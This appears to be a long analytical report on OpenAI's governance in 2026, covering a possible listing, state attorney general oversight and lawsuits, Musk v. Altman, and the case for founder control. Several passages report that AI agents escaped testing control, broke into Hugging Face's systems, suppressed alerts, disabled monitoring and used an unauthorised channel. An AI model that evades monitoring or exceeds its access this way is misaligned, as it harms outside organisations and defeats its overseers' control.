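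A listing would give outsiders far more information about Altman's conduct. OpenAI would have to publish audited accounts and describe significant transactions in which its directors or top executives have a personal interest. These would probably include some of its dealings with companies in which Altman owns stakes. It would also have to report the departure of a director or the chief executive within four business days. If a director resigned over a disagreement about how the company operates, OpenAI would have to describe the disagreement by the same deadline. Toner and McCauley spent months giving partial accounts of their disagreement.

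The rule would cover the Group's directors, but not Zico Kolter or Paul Christiano, the two directors best placed to object on safety, who sit only on the Foundation's board. If Christiano resigned because the Safety and Security Committee had approved a model he thought dangerous, the Group would not automatically have to tell shareholders why. Investors would probably learn the reason anyway, since he could speak publicly.

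Shareholders could also sue more easily once OpenAI is listed. Under Delaware law, shareholders who claim that a public benefit corporation's directors failed to balance profit against the public benefit must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion that is $25bn, which rules out almost everyone except the largest backers. After a listing, shares worth $2m are enough, so thousands of funds and many former employees would qualify.

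Investors who sued would not easily win. Delaware law protects directors who made an informed, disinterested decision that a sensible person could have made. A shareholder could also sue because OpenAI had been too careful about profits, or not careful enough, so the change does not clearly favour either side.

Lawsuits over false statements might constrain Altman more. Federal law already forbids a private company to mislead people who buy its shares, and that covers OpenAI's funding rounds and tender offers. After a listing, the law would also apply to what he told millions of possible buyers in interviews and earnings calls, and investors could sue together in one case. Altman has a reputation for telling different people different things, so he would have a strong reason to check his words. But the company or its insurer usually pays to settle these suits, so he might lose little himself.

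OpenAI's shares would also have a public price. News about the company already moves other companies' shares. Mint reports that chipmakers' shares fell sharply in December after the *Wall Street Journal* wrote that OpenAI was missing its sales targets. If investors lost confidence in Altman, the price would show it the same day, and his supporters could not dismiss it as the complaint of a few former colleagues. But a public price would make it riskier for the board to remove him without preparing investors. A 10% fall would wipe out $125bn in a morning, and the directors would have to defend their decision with the price in public view.

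A listing would leave the votes much as they are. The Foundation would still appoint the Group's directors, provided that its Class N stock survived the offering, and new shareholders would not have the usual right to elect directors. Activist funds, which normally gain influence by threatening to replace directors, could not do so at OpenAI. Small investors would even make it harder to outvote the Foundation, because many of them never vote. After the $80bn listing in the table, if shareholders who never voted held 13% of the company, the Foundation could block the removal of a director even if every other shareholder supported it.

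## Attorneys general, courts and outside auditors

Investors can refuse to fund OpenAI, but an attorney general can take it to court, where a judge can give its managers binding orders. Any state can sue a company that harms its residents. The attorneys general of Delaware and California are also responsible for keeping charities to their stated purpose, and a charity controls OpenAI. In 2025 they got OpenAI to change a restructuring plan it had already announced.

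### Why two states supervise OpenAI

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, has authority over the OpenAI Foundation because it is a Delaware corporation. Shareholders of an ordinary company can sue directors who neglect their duties, but the Foundation has no shareholders, and its beneficiaries, all of humanity, cannot practically organise a lawsuit. Delaware law therefore makes the attorney general the beneficiaries' representative, according to the Delaware Department of Justice.

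California has authority because the Foundation works and keeps its assets there. In its memorandum with OpenAI, the California Attorney General's Office (2025) cites a state law that makes the attorney general, Rob Bonta, responsible for supervising charities that do business in California, including those from other states. He must protect their assets and see that they follow their founding documents.

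OpenAI's founding document states its mission and rules out private gain as a purpose. In an open letter of April 2025, the coalition Not For Private Gain explained that the nonprofit's directors therefore owe the public a legal duty, which the two attorneys general can enforce. If the directors approve a deal that clearly threatens the charitable purpose, it isn't legally binding, even if none of them personally gains from it.

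The December 2024 plan would have made this protection nearly useless. Jennings and Bonta could still have supervised the nonprofit, but a new company outside its control would have developed the AI. Only the new company's shareholders could have sued its directors for striking the wrong balance between profit and public benefit, and most of them would have wanted more profit.

### How the review changed the restructuring

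Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news reports that OpenAI wanted to convert to a for-profit business. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis as financial adviser, and worked with Bonta. His inquiry took a year and a half and included "extensive negotiations", according to the California Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control, and the two officials then spent about five months on the terms.

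The table compares the structure OpenAI had, the one it proposed and the one it ended up with.

| | Structure since 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Structure of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the business | The nonprofit's board | The new company's own board | The Foundation, by choosing the Group's directors |
| Duty when profit and mission conflict | Mission first | Balance the two | Mission only on safety and security, otherwise balance |
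| Who can enforce a duty to the public | Both attorneys general | Nobody, as far as the business is concerned | Both attorneys general, through the Foundation |
| Investors' profits | Capped | Cap reportedly removed | No cap |

Neither attorney general had to sue. The possibility was probably enough, because a lawsuit by either state could easily have lasted beyond SoftBank's funding deadline at the end of 2025. The deadline also put some pressure on the attorneys general, who could have been blamed for costing a large local employer its funding, but OpenAI stood to lose the money.

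This is the clearest known case since 2023 of an outside body changing what OpenAI's leadership had proposed. Jennings's office has an interest in claiming the credit, but she and Bonta, unlike the plan's other opponents, could ask a court to block the deal.

The officials did not get everything back, as the cap on investors' profits disappeared. Not For Private Gain still calls the restructuring "a major loss for the public", though it accepts that the nonprofit kept its most important responsibility, overseeing safety.

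### What the state agreements require

Under the California memorandum, the Foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of these changes:

- a change of control of the Group;
- a change to the mission in the Group's charter;
- a charter amendment that ends the Foundation's sole right to appoint the Group's directors, or materially weakens its Class N stock;
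- a move of either headquarters out of California.

The 21 days begin only when OpenAI's notice contains all the material facts. The attorney general may hire experts to study the proposal and charge the Foundation for the cost. He has no veto, so if he objected, he would have to persuade a judge to stop the change before the Foundation went ahead. Three weeks is enough time to ask for a temporary order if his office starts at once.

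Members of a Foundation board committee on mission and strategy must also be available to meet his office twice a year, and senior people from the Group every quarter, or more often if needed. These meetings could give him early warning of a problem, but nothing about them is public. The memorandum doesn't specify which senior people attend, so the Group could send Altman.

The annual public report is the only one of these duties that outsiders can easily check. OpenAI had not published one by September 2026, and it is unclear whether it met the late October deadline for the first. The memorandum has few requirements for the report's contents, so OpenAI could probably comply with a few pages about its charitable grants.

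If the two sides disagree about any of this, the San Francisco Superior Court decides. Neither can end the agreement without the other's consent. The memorandum sets no fines, so a judge would most likely just order OpenAI to do what it had promised.

Bonta could also make a larger threat, to challenge the restructuring itself. He agreed not to object to it on condition that OpenAI had given him accurate information and left out nothing material. If he found that OpenAI had misled him, he could argue that his promise no longer held. But he would have trouble getting a court to undo the restructuring, because investors have since put well over $100bn into the new company.

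The agreements do not cover the choice of chief executive, so the Group's board can keep Altman, dismiss him or appoint someone else without telling either state. This helps a board that wants him out, since it would not have to give three weeks' notice.

Attorneys general have sometimes forced out the head of a nonprofit. New York's attorney general sued the National Rifle Association and its longtime leader, Wayne LaPierre, who resigned just before the trial in January 2024. A jury found that he had misused the organisation's money, and a judge later barred him from paid positions there for ten years. A similar case against Altman would be harder to bring because nobody has shown that he took the nonprofit's money. He also works for the Group, so the most direct penalty would be losing his seat on the Foundation's board.

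### California's response to the Hugging Face attack

After the break-in of July 2026, a coalition of states demanded more transparency from OpenAI in August (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start" (Shopifreaks, *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). At the end of that month he served OpenAI with a subpoena that also covered other security incidents (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

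On 16 November Bonta sued both the Foundation and the Group. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested models under strict control while it "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. It also says OpenAI recently admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

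Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke California's ban on unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. He wants the court to order changes, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and fine each defendant $2,500 for every violation.

The size of the fine depends on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted once, each of the two defendants would owe $200,000. If each misled customer counted, and there were a million of them, each defendant would owe $2.5bn.

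The court order matters more for Altman. Although Bonta did not name him as a defendant, an injunction against a company also binds the officers who know about it, and a judge can punish them for contempt if they defy it. If the court barred OpenAI from testing a model's hacking ability without working monitors, for example, Altman could not override that order to meet a launch date. No internal body has ever imposed a rule on him backed by such a threat.

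OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He has a point, since models from Anthropic and Meta have also broken into other organisations' systems. But OpenAI's incident was probably the most serious, and the company says it missed early warnings.

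Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. According to the complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI handed over "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively. The charge of obstruction is hard to judge yet, because Bonta sued less than seven weeks after announcing the September subpoena, which is quick for a dispute over documents.

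Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's disclosures. In October the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If admissions like this lead to lawsuits, OpenAI and its rivals may publish less. The state can answer that it sued partly because OpenAI disclosed too little, and that a court can order the company to disclose the rest.

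That power to compel evidence could help answer questions the directors have left open. Bonta's lawyers could ask for the Safety and Security Committee's papers and question its members under oath about what they knew before July. The Foundation's directors are supposed to oversee the Group, but they now have to defend themselves beside it in the same case. Their lawyers will probably advise them not to criticise the Group's safety record in writing.

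The suit does not directly test the state agreements, because any company could face the same two claims, but that may be an advantage. President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety. The federal government would find it harder to override rules against deceiving customers and endangering the public, because they apply to every business.

Bonta also had reasons to go easy on OpenAI. AI companies have helped turn California's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), and about half of this year's AI investment in the state went to OpenAI and Anthropic. The 2025 memorandum emphasizes jobs and tax revenue, and its first clause keeps OpenAI's headquarters in California. Still, he sued the company a year later, which suggests that he is fairly independent of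 it. It is unclear whether Jennings has taken any formal step in Delaware since July.

At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI, mostly over harm that ChatGPT had allegedly done to children and vulnerable adults. Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026, and its attorney general named Altman personally alongside five OpenAI companies. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten claims, including fraud and negligence, and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. A judgment against Altman would apply even if he left OpenAI. Florida's reported demands do not include his removal.

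### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk's lawsuit is the only publicly known case that asked a court to remove Altman. Musk, who gave OpenAI $38m before he left its board in 2018, claimed that Altman and Greg Brockman had betrayed a shared plan to keep it a nonprofit working for humanity, and had enriched themselves through its for-profit arm. He sued Microsoft too. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports that he also sought $150bn in damages and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring.

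OpenAI called the case an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Musk's earlier plans for OpenAI weakened his claim of betrayal. In early 2018 he had wanted to run it himself, by merging it with Tesla or becoming the majority owner of a for-profit arm, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

The outcome depended on when the alleged harm occurred. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment (profiting unfairly at someone else's expense). He sued in August 2024, so the first claim failed if the harm came before August 2021, and the second if it came before August 2022. For the third claim, presumably the one against Microsoft, the cut-off was November 2021. OpenAI had announced its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, but Musk argued that he understood the full extent of the change only in 2023.

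On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, the nine jurors unanimously found that Elon Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted it and dismissed his claims. Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether Altman had broken his promises or whether a court could remove him for it.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It is unclear whether he has. A separate case there, between his company xAI and OpenAI, concerns trade secrets. Winning an appeal would only revive Musk's claims. He would still have to prove them and then persuade a judge to dismiss the head of a rival company, which seems unlikely.

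Musk's defeat does not prevent the states from suing OpenAI. California law gives its attorney general ten years to sue over a charity's assets, so Bonta could still sue over some of the conduct that Musk challenged too late. Bonta's agreement not to object to the restructuring would make that awkward, but it does not cover everything OpenAI did before 2025.

Even so, the Associated Press' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) says Altman has "hardly emerged unscathed" from the trial, because witnesses testified under oath that he was dishonest.

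### Federal inquiries and voluntary promises

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI laboratories, an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026. The FTC usually settles such cases with a 20-year order, which sometimes names the chief executive. After a data breach at Drizly, an alcohol delivery service, a 2023 FTC order required the company's chief executive to run a proper security programme at his future companies too. A similar order could bind Altman personally, but the investigation is at an early stage and may end without a case.

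Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry into the Hugging Face attack in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. Senators can demand documents and question Altman in public, but they can't order him to change anything unless Congress passes a law.

On 29 September six technology companies signed an accord with Trump at the White House on what he calls "super intelligence". Brockman signed for OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The companies promised "robust internal controls", an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord is voluntary, so neither the government nor a court can enforce it.

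OpenAI already had a board committee on safety, so the auditor would be the more useful addition, but how useful depends on whom it answers to. At a listed company, the board's audit committee hires the financial auditor, and the chief executive can't dismiss it. If OpenAI's auditor answered to the Safety and Security Committee on similar terms, part-time directors would have a source of information that management did not control. If it answered to Altman or Brockman, they could choose what it examined and replace it when they disliked the result.

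Altman has also promised to let outside evaluators work inside OpenAI, matching a commitment that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made for his own company in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Evaluators inside OpenAI might have noticed the agents' unauthorised channel in May, or at least asked why nobody was monitoring the tests. Altman could easily withdraw the promise, but the Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards before a model is released, and it could probably require access for the evaluators as one of them.

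## The argument for a strong chief executive

Few of the people and institutions that might restrain Sam Altman can do so quickly, and several rely on his cooperation. Critics usually call this a fault in OpenAI's governance, but many founders and investors would call it an advantage. They think a company in a fast and expensive race needs one person who can commit it to a plan and expects to keep the job long enough to carry it out.

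### Why investors and founders want one person in charge

The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz set out the general case in *Why We Prefer Founding CEOs* (2010), years before his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, bought shares in OpenAI. He thought professional managers were good at getting the most out of an existing product but bad at finding the next one, and that founders were the reverse. He argued that founders know the company in detail, and that staff will accept a painful change of direction from a founder that they would resist from a newcomer.

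Paul Graham, who co-founded the startup investor Y Combinator and chose Altman to succeed him there, went further in *Founder Mode* (2024). He believed that the standard advice to founders, to hire good managers and leave them alone, had damaged many companies. He also admitted that nobody had properly described what founders should do instead, and predicted that those who couldn't delegate would use the alternative as an excuse.

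At a laboratory like OpenAI, speed matters most in decisions about computing and money. Data centres take years to build, and chipmakers sell much of their output long in advance, so a laboratory has to order computing power before it knows what its next models will need. OpenAI has promised to buy $250bn of cloud computing from Microsoft alone. If part-time directors insisted on a full study before each such contract, a rival might take the capacity first. Suppliers and investors also want to deal with someone who will still have authority in a year's time.

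The 2023 dismissal is the best evidence for this argument. The board had the power to dismiss Altman so that it could protect the mission, but using that power almost sent the researchers and much of their knowledge to Microsoft, a company whose directors answer to shareholders. Someone who cares only about safety could reasonably conclude that a removal power this easy to use was a danger to the mission.

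Altman makes a narrower argument about outside pressure. At OpenAI's developer conference in September 2026, he said that going public during a major change in what its models could do might push the company to put investors' expectations before safety, according to Mint's *Sam Altman Reveals Why OpenAI Is Staying Private*. Anthropic accepts the same risk but addresses it through its voting structure. Its seven founders keep a majority of the general shareholder vote because they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to the filing quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

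### The theory of protected control

The law professors Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani turned this intuition into a theory in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016). A founder may believe that her strategy will earn far more than investors expect, without being able to prove it. Explaining it fully might help competitors, and sensible people might still disagree. Investors who can dismiss her may do so when the strategy looks bad, before it has had time to work, so she asks for control that they can't take away. They may rationally agree, because if she is right they share the profits in proportion to their shares.

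Henry Ford's early career fits the theory well. He left his second car company in 1902 after falling out with its backers, who turned it into Cadillac. He gradually won control of his third company and built the Model T there. OpenAI had a vision of this kind too. It bet early that models would keep improving if it made them much larger, which many experts doubted.

Protected control is also risky, because a founder whom nobody can dismiss may overpay herself or cling to a failing plan. Goshen and Hamdani accept some of that risk. They want the law to leave her in control but let other shareholders sue over deals in which she profits at their expense.

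Founders of ordinary start-ups rarely get this much protection. Venture capital firms usually take board seats along with their shares, and Fan and Nguyen describe how investors who control the board can influence the hiring and firing of senior managers. Many founders therefore run their start-ups knowing they may lose their jobs, which makes it possible to compare those who kept control with those who gave it up.

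### What the studies found

*Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance* (Fahlenbrach, 2009) compares large American public companies run by their founders, 11% of the total, with those run by later chief executives. The founder-run companies spent more on research and equipment, and kept their acquisitions closer to their main business. An investor who put equal amounts into each of them from 1993 to 2002 would have beaten comparable shares by 8.3% a year, or by 4.4% after adjusting for differences in industry, company and chief executive.

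That large effect supports Horowitz's view that founders invest more boldly. But the study measured who ran a company, not how hard he was to remove. Boards and investors had also already pushed out many of the bad founders, so those still in charge of large public companies were a selected group. The results may therefore depend partly on the power to remove founders, which advocates of strong founders want to limit.

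In *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (2017), Noam Wasserman used data on 6,130 American start-ups to compare founders' control with the value investors put on the company just before a new investment. He measured control by whether the founder controlled the board, was chief executive, or both. Each additional level of control went with a valuation 17.1% to 22.0% lower. If investors valued a start-up at $100m when its founder had given up both, they would have valued a similar one at roughly $61m to $69m when the founder had kept both.

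Some of this gap probably exists because founders give up control to get money and experienced people, which make the company more valuable. The causation could also run the other way, since investors who want to take over a board will choose the most promising companies. OpenAI's history fits the first explanation. In 2023 Altman had neither control of its board nor a controlling stake, yet the company had secured about $13bn from Microsoft. The publicly reported funding conditions since then have concerned OpenAI's structure, not Altman's job.

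How long control lasts also seems to matter. Companies with two classes of shares usually let a founder hold most of the votes with a minority of the stock. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018), by Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste, compares such companies with similar ones that had one vote per share, starting from the day they listed. Investors initially valued the companies with unequal votes more highly, but the premium disappeared within six to nine years.

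*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports figures from Jay Ritter that look more favourable to founders. Technology companies that have listed with unequal votes since 1980 beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The two results agree, since three years falls well inside the period in which the other study found a premium. But founders of the most sought-after companies can most easily insist on extra votes, so there would be a similar gap even if the votes had no effect. In 2025, 41% of American listings had more than one share class, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

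If OpenAI listed in 2027 with similar protection and followed the average, its premium would disappear between 2033 and 2036. That is a long wait at a company that has said it might fully automate AI research within 18 months.

In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel explained why founders keep control after it has stopped being useful. A founder who owns 5% of a company worth $100bn would gain $500m by stepping aside for a leader who would make it worth $110bn. If she values being in charge at $1bn, she will stay, even though the other shareholders lose. A smaller stake would give her even less to gain by leaving. Bebchuk and Kastiel proposed that unequal voting rights should expire after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless the other shareholders voted to renew them.

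They accept that protecting a strong founder can be worthwhile early on, but they object to making that protection permanent. OpenAI's reported two-thirds rule for dismissing the chief executive has no known expiry date.

### Altman's stake in the outcome

The 5% in that example matters because Altman has no direct share of OpenAI. He confirmed this to Vanity Fair and said his only exposure was a "tiny, tiny sliver" through an old Y Combinator investment (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*). His salary is reportedly about $76,000 a year (NDTV Profit, *$30 Billion Mistake?*). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had urged him to take shares, and Altman now says he should have listened.

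The theory of protected control assumes that the person in control owns a large stake in the company. A founder with such a stake loses more than anyone when her vision fails, so other investors can trust her judgment without understanding it. If OpenAI lost half its value, Altman would lose his reputation and perhaps his job, but hardly any money. By the reasoning in Bebchuk and Kastiel's example, he would gain nothing from making way for a better leader.

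Altman's money is in other companies, some of which do business with OpenAI. Investor.bg's *Шефът на OpenAI Алтман притежава дял за над 2 млрд. долара* describes an exhibit from the Musk trial that valued his holdings at the end of 2025, including $1.7bn in the nuclear fusion company Helion Energy, $633m in the payments company Stripe and $258m in Retro Biosciences, which works on treatments for ageing. If a contract with OpenAI raised Helion's value by a tenth, he would gain $170m, while the same rise in OpenAI's value would bring him almost nothing.

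Altman testified that he handled these conflicts properly. In late 2022 he asked the board to consider working with Helion, but he said he took no part in the 2024 agreement for either company and did not sign it. He left Helion's board in March 2026 while the companies were discussing a larger deal. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, also accused him of an obvious conflict over a content partnership with Reddit, in which he was a large shareholder. Altman answered that others had been in the room and that the board was to approve the final terms. Ten Republican attorneys general were unconvinced and asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine OpenAI's documents before any listing.

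None of this shows that he put his own investments first. But Goshen and Hamdani's bargain depends on someone being able to police such deals, and at OpenAI that job falls largely to the directors he is supposed to be protected from. The harder he is to dismiss, the more the arrangement relies on him to step aside voluntarily.

Altman's lack of shares also has an advantage, since he doesn't personally lose billions when he delays a model. He told Vanity Fair that if the mission and returns ever conflicted, the mission would come first, and that if the share price fell, "then it falls". That is easier for him to say than for Brockman, whose stake is worth nearly $30bn. If Altman were given 1% of the company, worth $12.5bn at its latest valuation, he would lose money when he made bad business decisions, but he would also have a new reason to release models on time.

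When an interviewer asked Altman whether he worked without shares for the sake of power, he replied that this "would be closer to true", adding that he wanted to have the most interesting and influential job in the world and to leave a mark. The answer is candid, and the motive is not unusual in a chief executive. But someone who values the job for its influence has a strong reason to keep it, which is the problem Bebchuk and Kastiel describe.

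Shares would not settle the matter anyway, because the worst harms from OpenAI's models could fall on people who own none of the company. Investors in a founder-controlled company accept the founder's control, and they pay less for their shares if they distrust her. Hugging Face had not agreed to anything like this before OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, and neither has anyone else who might suffer much worse harm. Asked about an estimate that AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone, Altman said he didn't know how anyone could calculate that. He added that whether the number was ten, eight or six, companies "cannot let egos or incentives for profit" get in the way, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI will not go public in 2026, says Sam Altman*.

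Defenders of founder control can reply that protecting outsiders is the law's job, not the board's. That is the usual arrangement, and it works tolerably for carmakers, which must meet detailed safety standards before selling a car. But governments have written far fewer rules for advanced AI. OpenAI's founders also set up a nonprofit because they thought an ordinary company would not protect the public well enough.

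Goshen and Hamdani's theory of protected control weighs against protecting Altman. The vision that outsiders were asked to trust in 2015 was the mission, and the structure gave the nonprofit the job of protecting it. Today the OpenAI Foundation holds special shares that nobody can take away and owns more than a fifth of the company. It looks much more like the theory's protected owner than Altman does, and such an owner would want to be free to replace the manager she had hired to carry out her vision.

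### Fast decisions and safe jobs

The case for a strong chief executive is mostly a case for letting him decide quickly. The board can do that by authorising him in advance to sign contracts up to a certain size or reassign computing power between teams, while keeping its power to dismiss him. Shareholder-owned companies work this way, and their suppliers sign contracts even though the chief executive might lose his job.

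OpenAI's record suggests that a chief executive can act freely even if the board can easily dismiss him. Until November 2023, a simple majority of the directors could remove Altman without giving a reason. In those years the company released GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Altman launched ChatGPT without telling the board. His critics complained that he moved too fast and told the directors too little, and nobody seriously claimed that the directors were slowing him down.

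A defender could answer that staff and investors ignored the risk in those years because nobody expected the board to act, and that they would take a similar power seriously now that it has. This argument has some merit. A chief executive who fears dismissal after every bad quarter will avoid projects that take ten years to produce results, and good researchers may prefer an employer that won't change leaders overnight.

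But that fear is normally about shareholders, and OpenAI's shareholders can't choose its directors. The Foundation's special shares already protect the company's long-term plans from the market. The two-thirds rule adds protection from OpenAI's own directors. They see far more of the company than investors do and don't have to meet a quarterly target, so it is hard to see which long-term project needs protecting from them.

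The chaos of 2023 is a better justification for the rule, but it is at least as good a reason to prepare dismissals more carefully as to make them rarer. Advocates of strong leaders will object that preparations leak, and that any attempt to remove someone so central would end the same way.

Uber's experience counts against that. In June 2017 several large investors forced its founder, Travis Kalanick, to resign as chief executive. More than 1,000 of Uber's well over 10,000 employees signed a petition for his return, but the board did not reinstate him. It appointed a successor from outside that August and listed the company in 2019. Months of public scandal had already given Uber's staff reasons to accept the change, and OpenAI's staff heard no such reasons. Uber's drivers were also easier to keep than a few hundred AI researchers with offers from competitors.

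A company that would collapse without its chief executive is also at risk if he falls ill or resigns, which no removal rule can prevent. Protecting his job postpones the problem, and may make it worse if everyone expects him to stay and nobody prepares a successor. Altman doesn't claim to be indispensable. When the podcaster Raj Shamani asked what he had done to make some 700 employees threaten to resign for him, Altman said it wasn't about him in particular and credited a group of people motivated by the same mission, according to Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026). He may have been modest, but if he was right, the staff could follow another leader who believed in the mission.

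### How Anthropic and Meta protect their founders

Anthropic, which listed on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026, gives its founders more formal power than Altman has, but its chief executive less protection. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Each founder will also own about 3.2% of the publicly traded class after the listing, which carries another 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If all seven voted together, they would have about 61% of the votes.

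However, those votes elect only three of Anthropic's seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects and can remove the other four. If Anthropic's board decides by simple majority, the default under Delaware law, those four could dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, even if every founder objected.

The founders also share their power. They decide by majority how to use the Class F share, so Amodei needs at least three of the others. If they can't agree, Lichtenberg explains, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's. It disappears once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days. This expiry rule is close to what Bebchuk and Kastiel wanted, but it depends on the founders leaving rather than on a date, and the other shareholders don't get to decide.

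Anthropic's arrangement has weaknesses. The founders helped to choose the first trustees, and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also found nothing in the prospectus explicitly requiring the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model, whereas OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has written authority to stop a release. Amodei's sister Daniela is Anthropic's president, chairs its board and sits on its nominations and governance committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on that committee, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that the company is exempt because the trust controls the board.

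The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares. If they all did, they would together own about 4.5% of the traded class and keep their 50.1% of the vote. By Bebchuk and Kastiel's reasoning, this would be dangerous because the founders would bear little of the cost of their mistakes. Anthropic's supporters could reply that founders who give their money away have less reason to put profit before safety. Both can be true, and the founders' remaining incentives would be influence and pride, much like Altman's.

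Meta's share structure protects Mark Zuckerberg personally. He owns roughly 13% of the company but has about 61% of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each. The directors could dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then replace them.

| | Chief executive's own stake | Who chooses the directors | What dismissing him would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No direct stake | The Foundation's board, which includes him | Reportedly six of the eight nonemployee directors |
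| Anthropic | About 3.2% of the traded shares | The trust chooses four, and the founders control the vote on three | Probably four of seven directors |
| Meta | About 13% | Zuckerberg, through his votes | A board majority that he would be able to replace |

Both sides of the argument can cite Meta. Zuckerberg spent heavily on virtual reality when many investors wanted him to stop, and in 2022 the shares lost nearly two thirds of their value. A board that answered to those investors might well have dismissed him. He cut costs, the shares almost tripled in 2023, and investors who had sold missed the gains. Zuckerberg had also lost tens of billions of dollars on paper, so he was risking his own money as well as theirs.

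On children's safety, the people who bore the consequences had not agreed to the risk. The Straits Times reports that Meta for years resisted shareholders who tried to raise the subject at its annual meetings, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18bn. Zuckerberg would bear a little over $2bn of that through his stake. A vote he couldn't override might have forced the company to deal with the problem sooner. OpenAI's risks resemble this case more than the virtual reality one, and its chief executive would not bear even a loss like Zuckerberg's.

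### Altman on his own power

Altman said much the same himself in a June 2023 Bloomberg interview. He said that the board's right to fire him was important and that "no one person should be trusted here". He added that he had no shares with extra votes and didn't want any. He was offering the fact that he could be fired as a reason for the public to accept how much influence he had.

Since his return, Altman has talked more about the danger of concentrated power in general. In June 2026 he wrote that a handful of companies or governments should not control AI (Business Today, *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power*, 2026). On 14 September he said progress could go very badly if humans lost control to AI or if power became concentrated in a single person or company, according to The Free Press Journal. An essay published under his and Brockman's names on 30 November said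 OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

Altman proposes competition as the remedy for concentrated power. "I don't think only us having it is good either," he told Shamani, according to NDTV's *Sam Altman On Why He Has Become A "Bad Guy"*, adding that the world would do better with several companies taking different approaches. Rivals limit how much power OpenAI can gain, but not what Altman can do inside the company, and they give him a reason to hurry. OpenAI's November essay makes a related point when it calls for shared standards so that cautious laboratories don't fall behind.

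Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman, argued in November 2026 that safety should not depend on trusting one person. Altman said something very similar in 2023. They disagree about what should replace that trust. Altman now looks mainly to competition, common standards and a nonprofit that he says will still govern OpenAI after a listing, while Toner wants outside rules that bind the company whoever runs it. She and Tasha McCauley had already argued in The Economist in 2024 that AI companies could not be relied on to govern themselves when doing so conflicted with profit.

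Altman also explained to Shamani why so many of his former colleagues had started rival laboratories. With stakes this high, he said, many people trust only themselves to build the technology. They decide that someone else's approach is bad, and therefore that they can't let him have the power. Shamani had mentioned Mira Murati, Ilya Sutskever, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, though Altman named nobody. His perceptive description also applies to any founder who asks for protection from dismissal. Such a founder will sincerely believe that keeping his job is good for the mission, so his own judgment can't establish whether it is.

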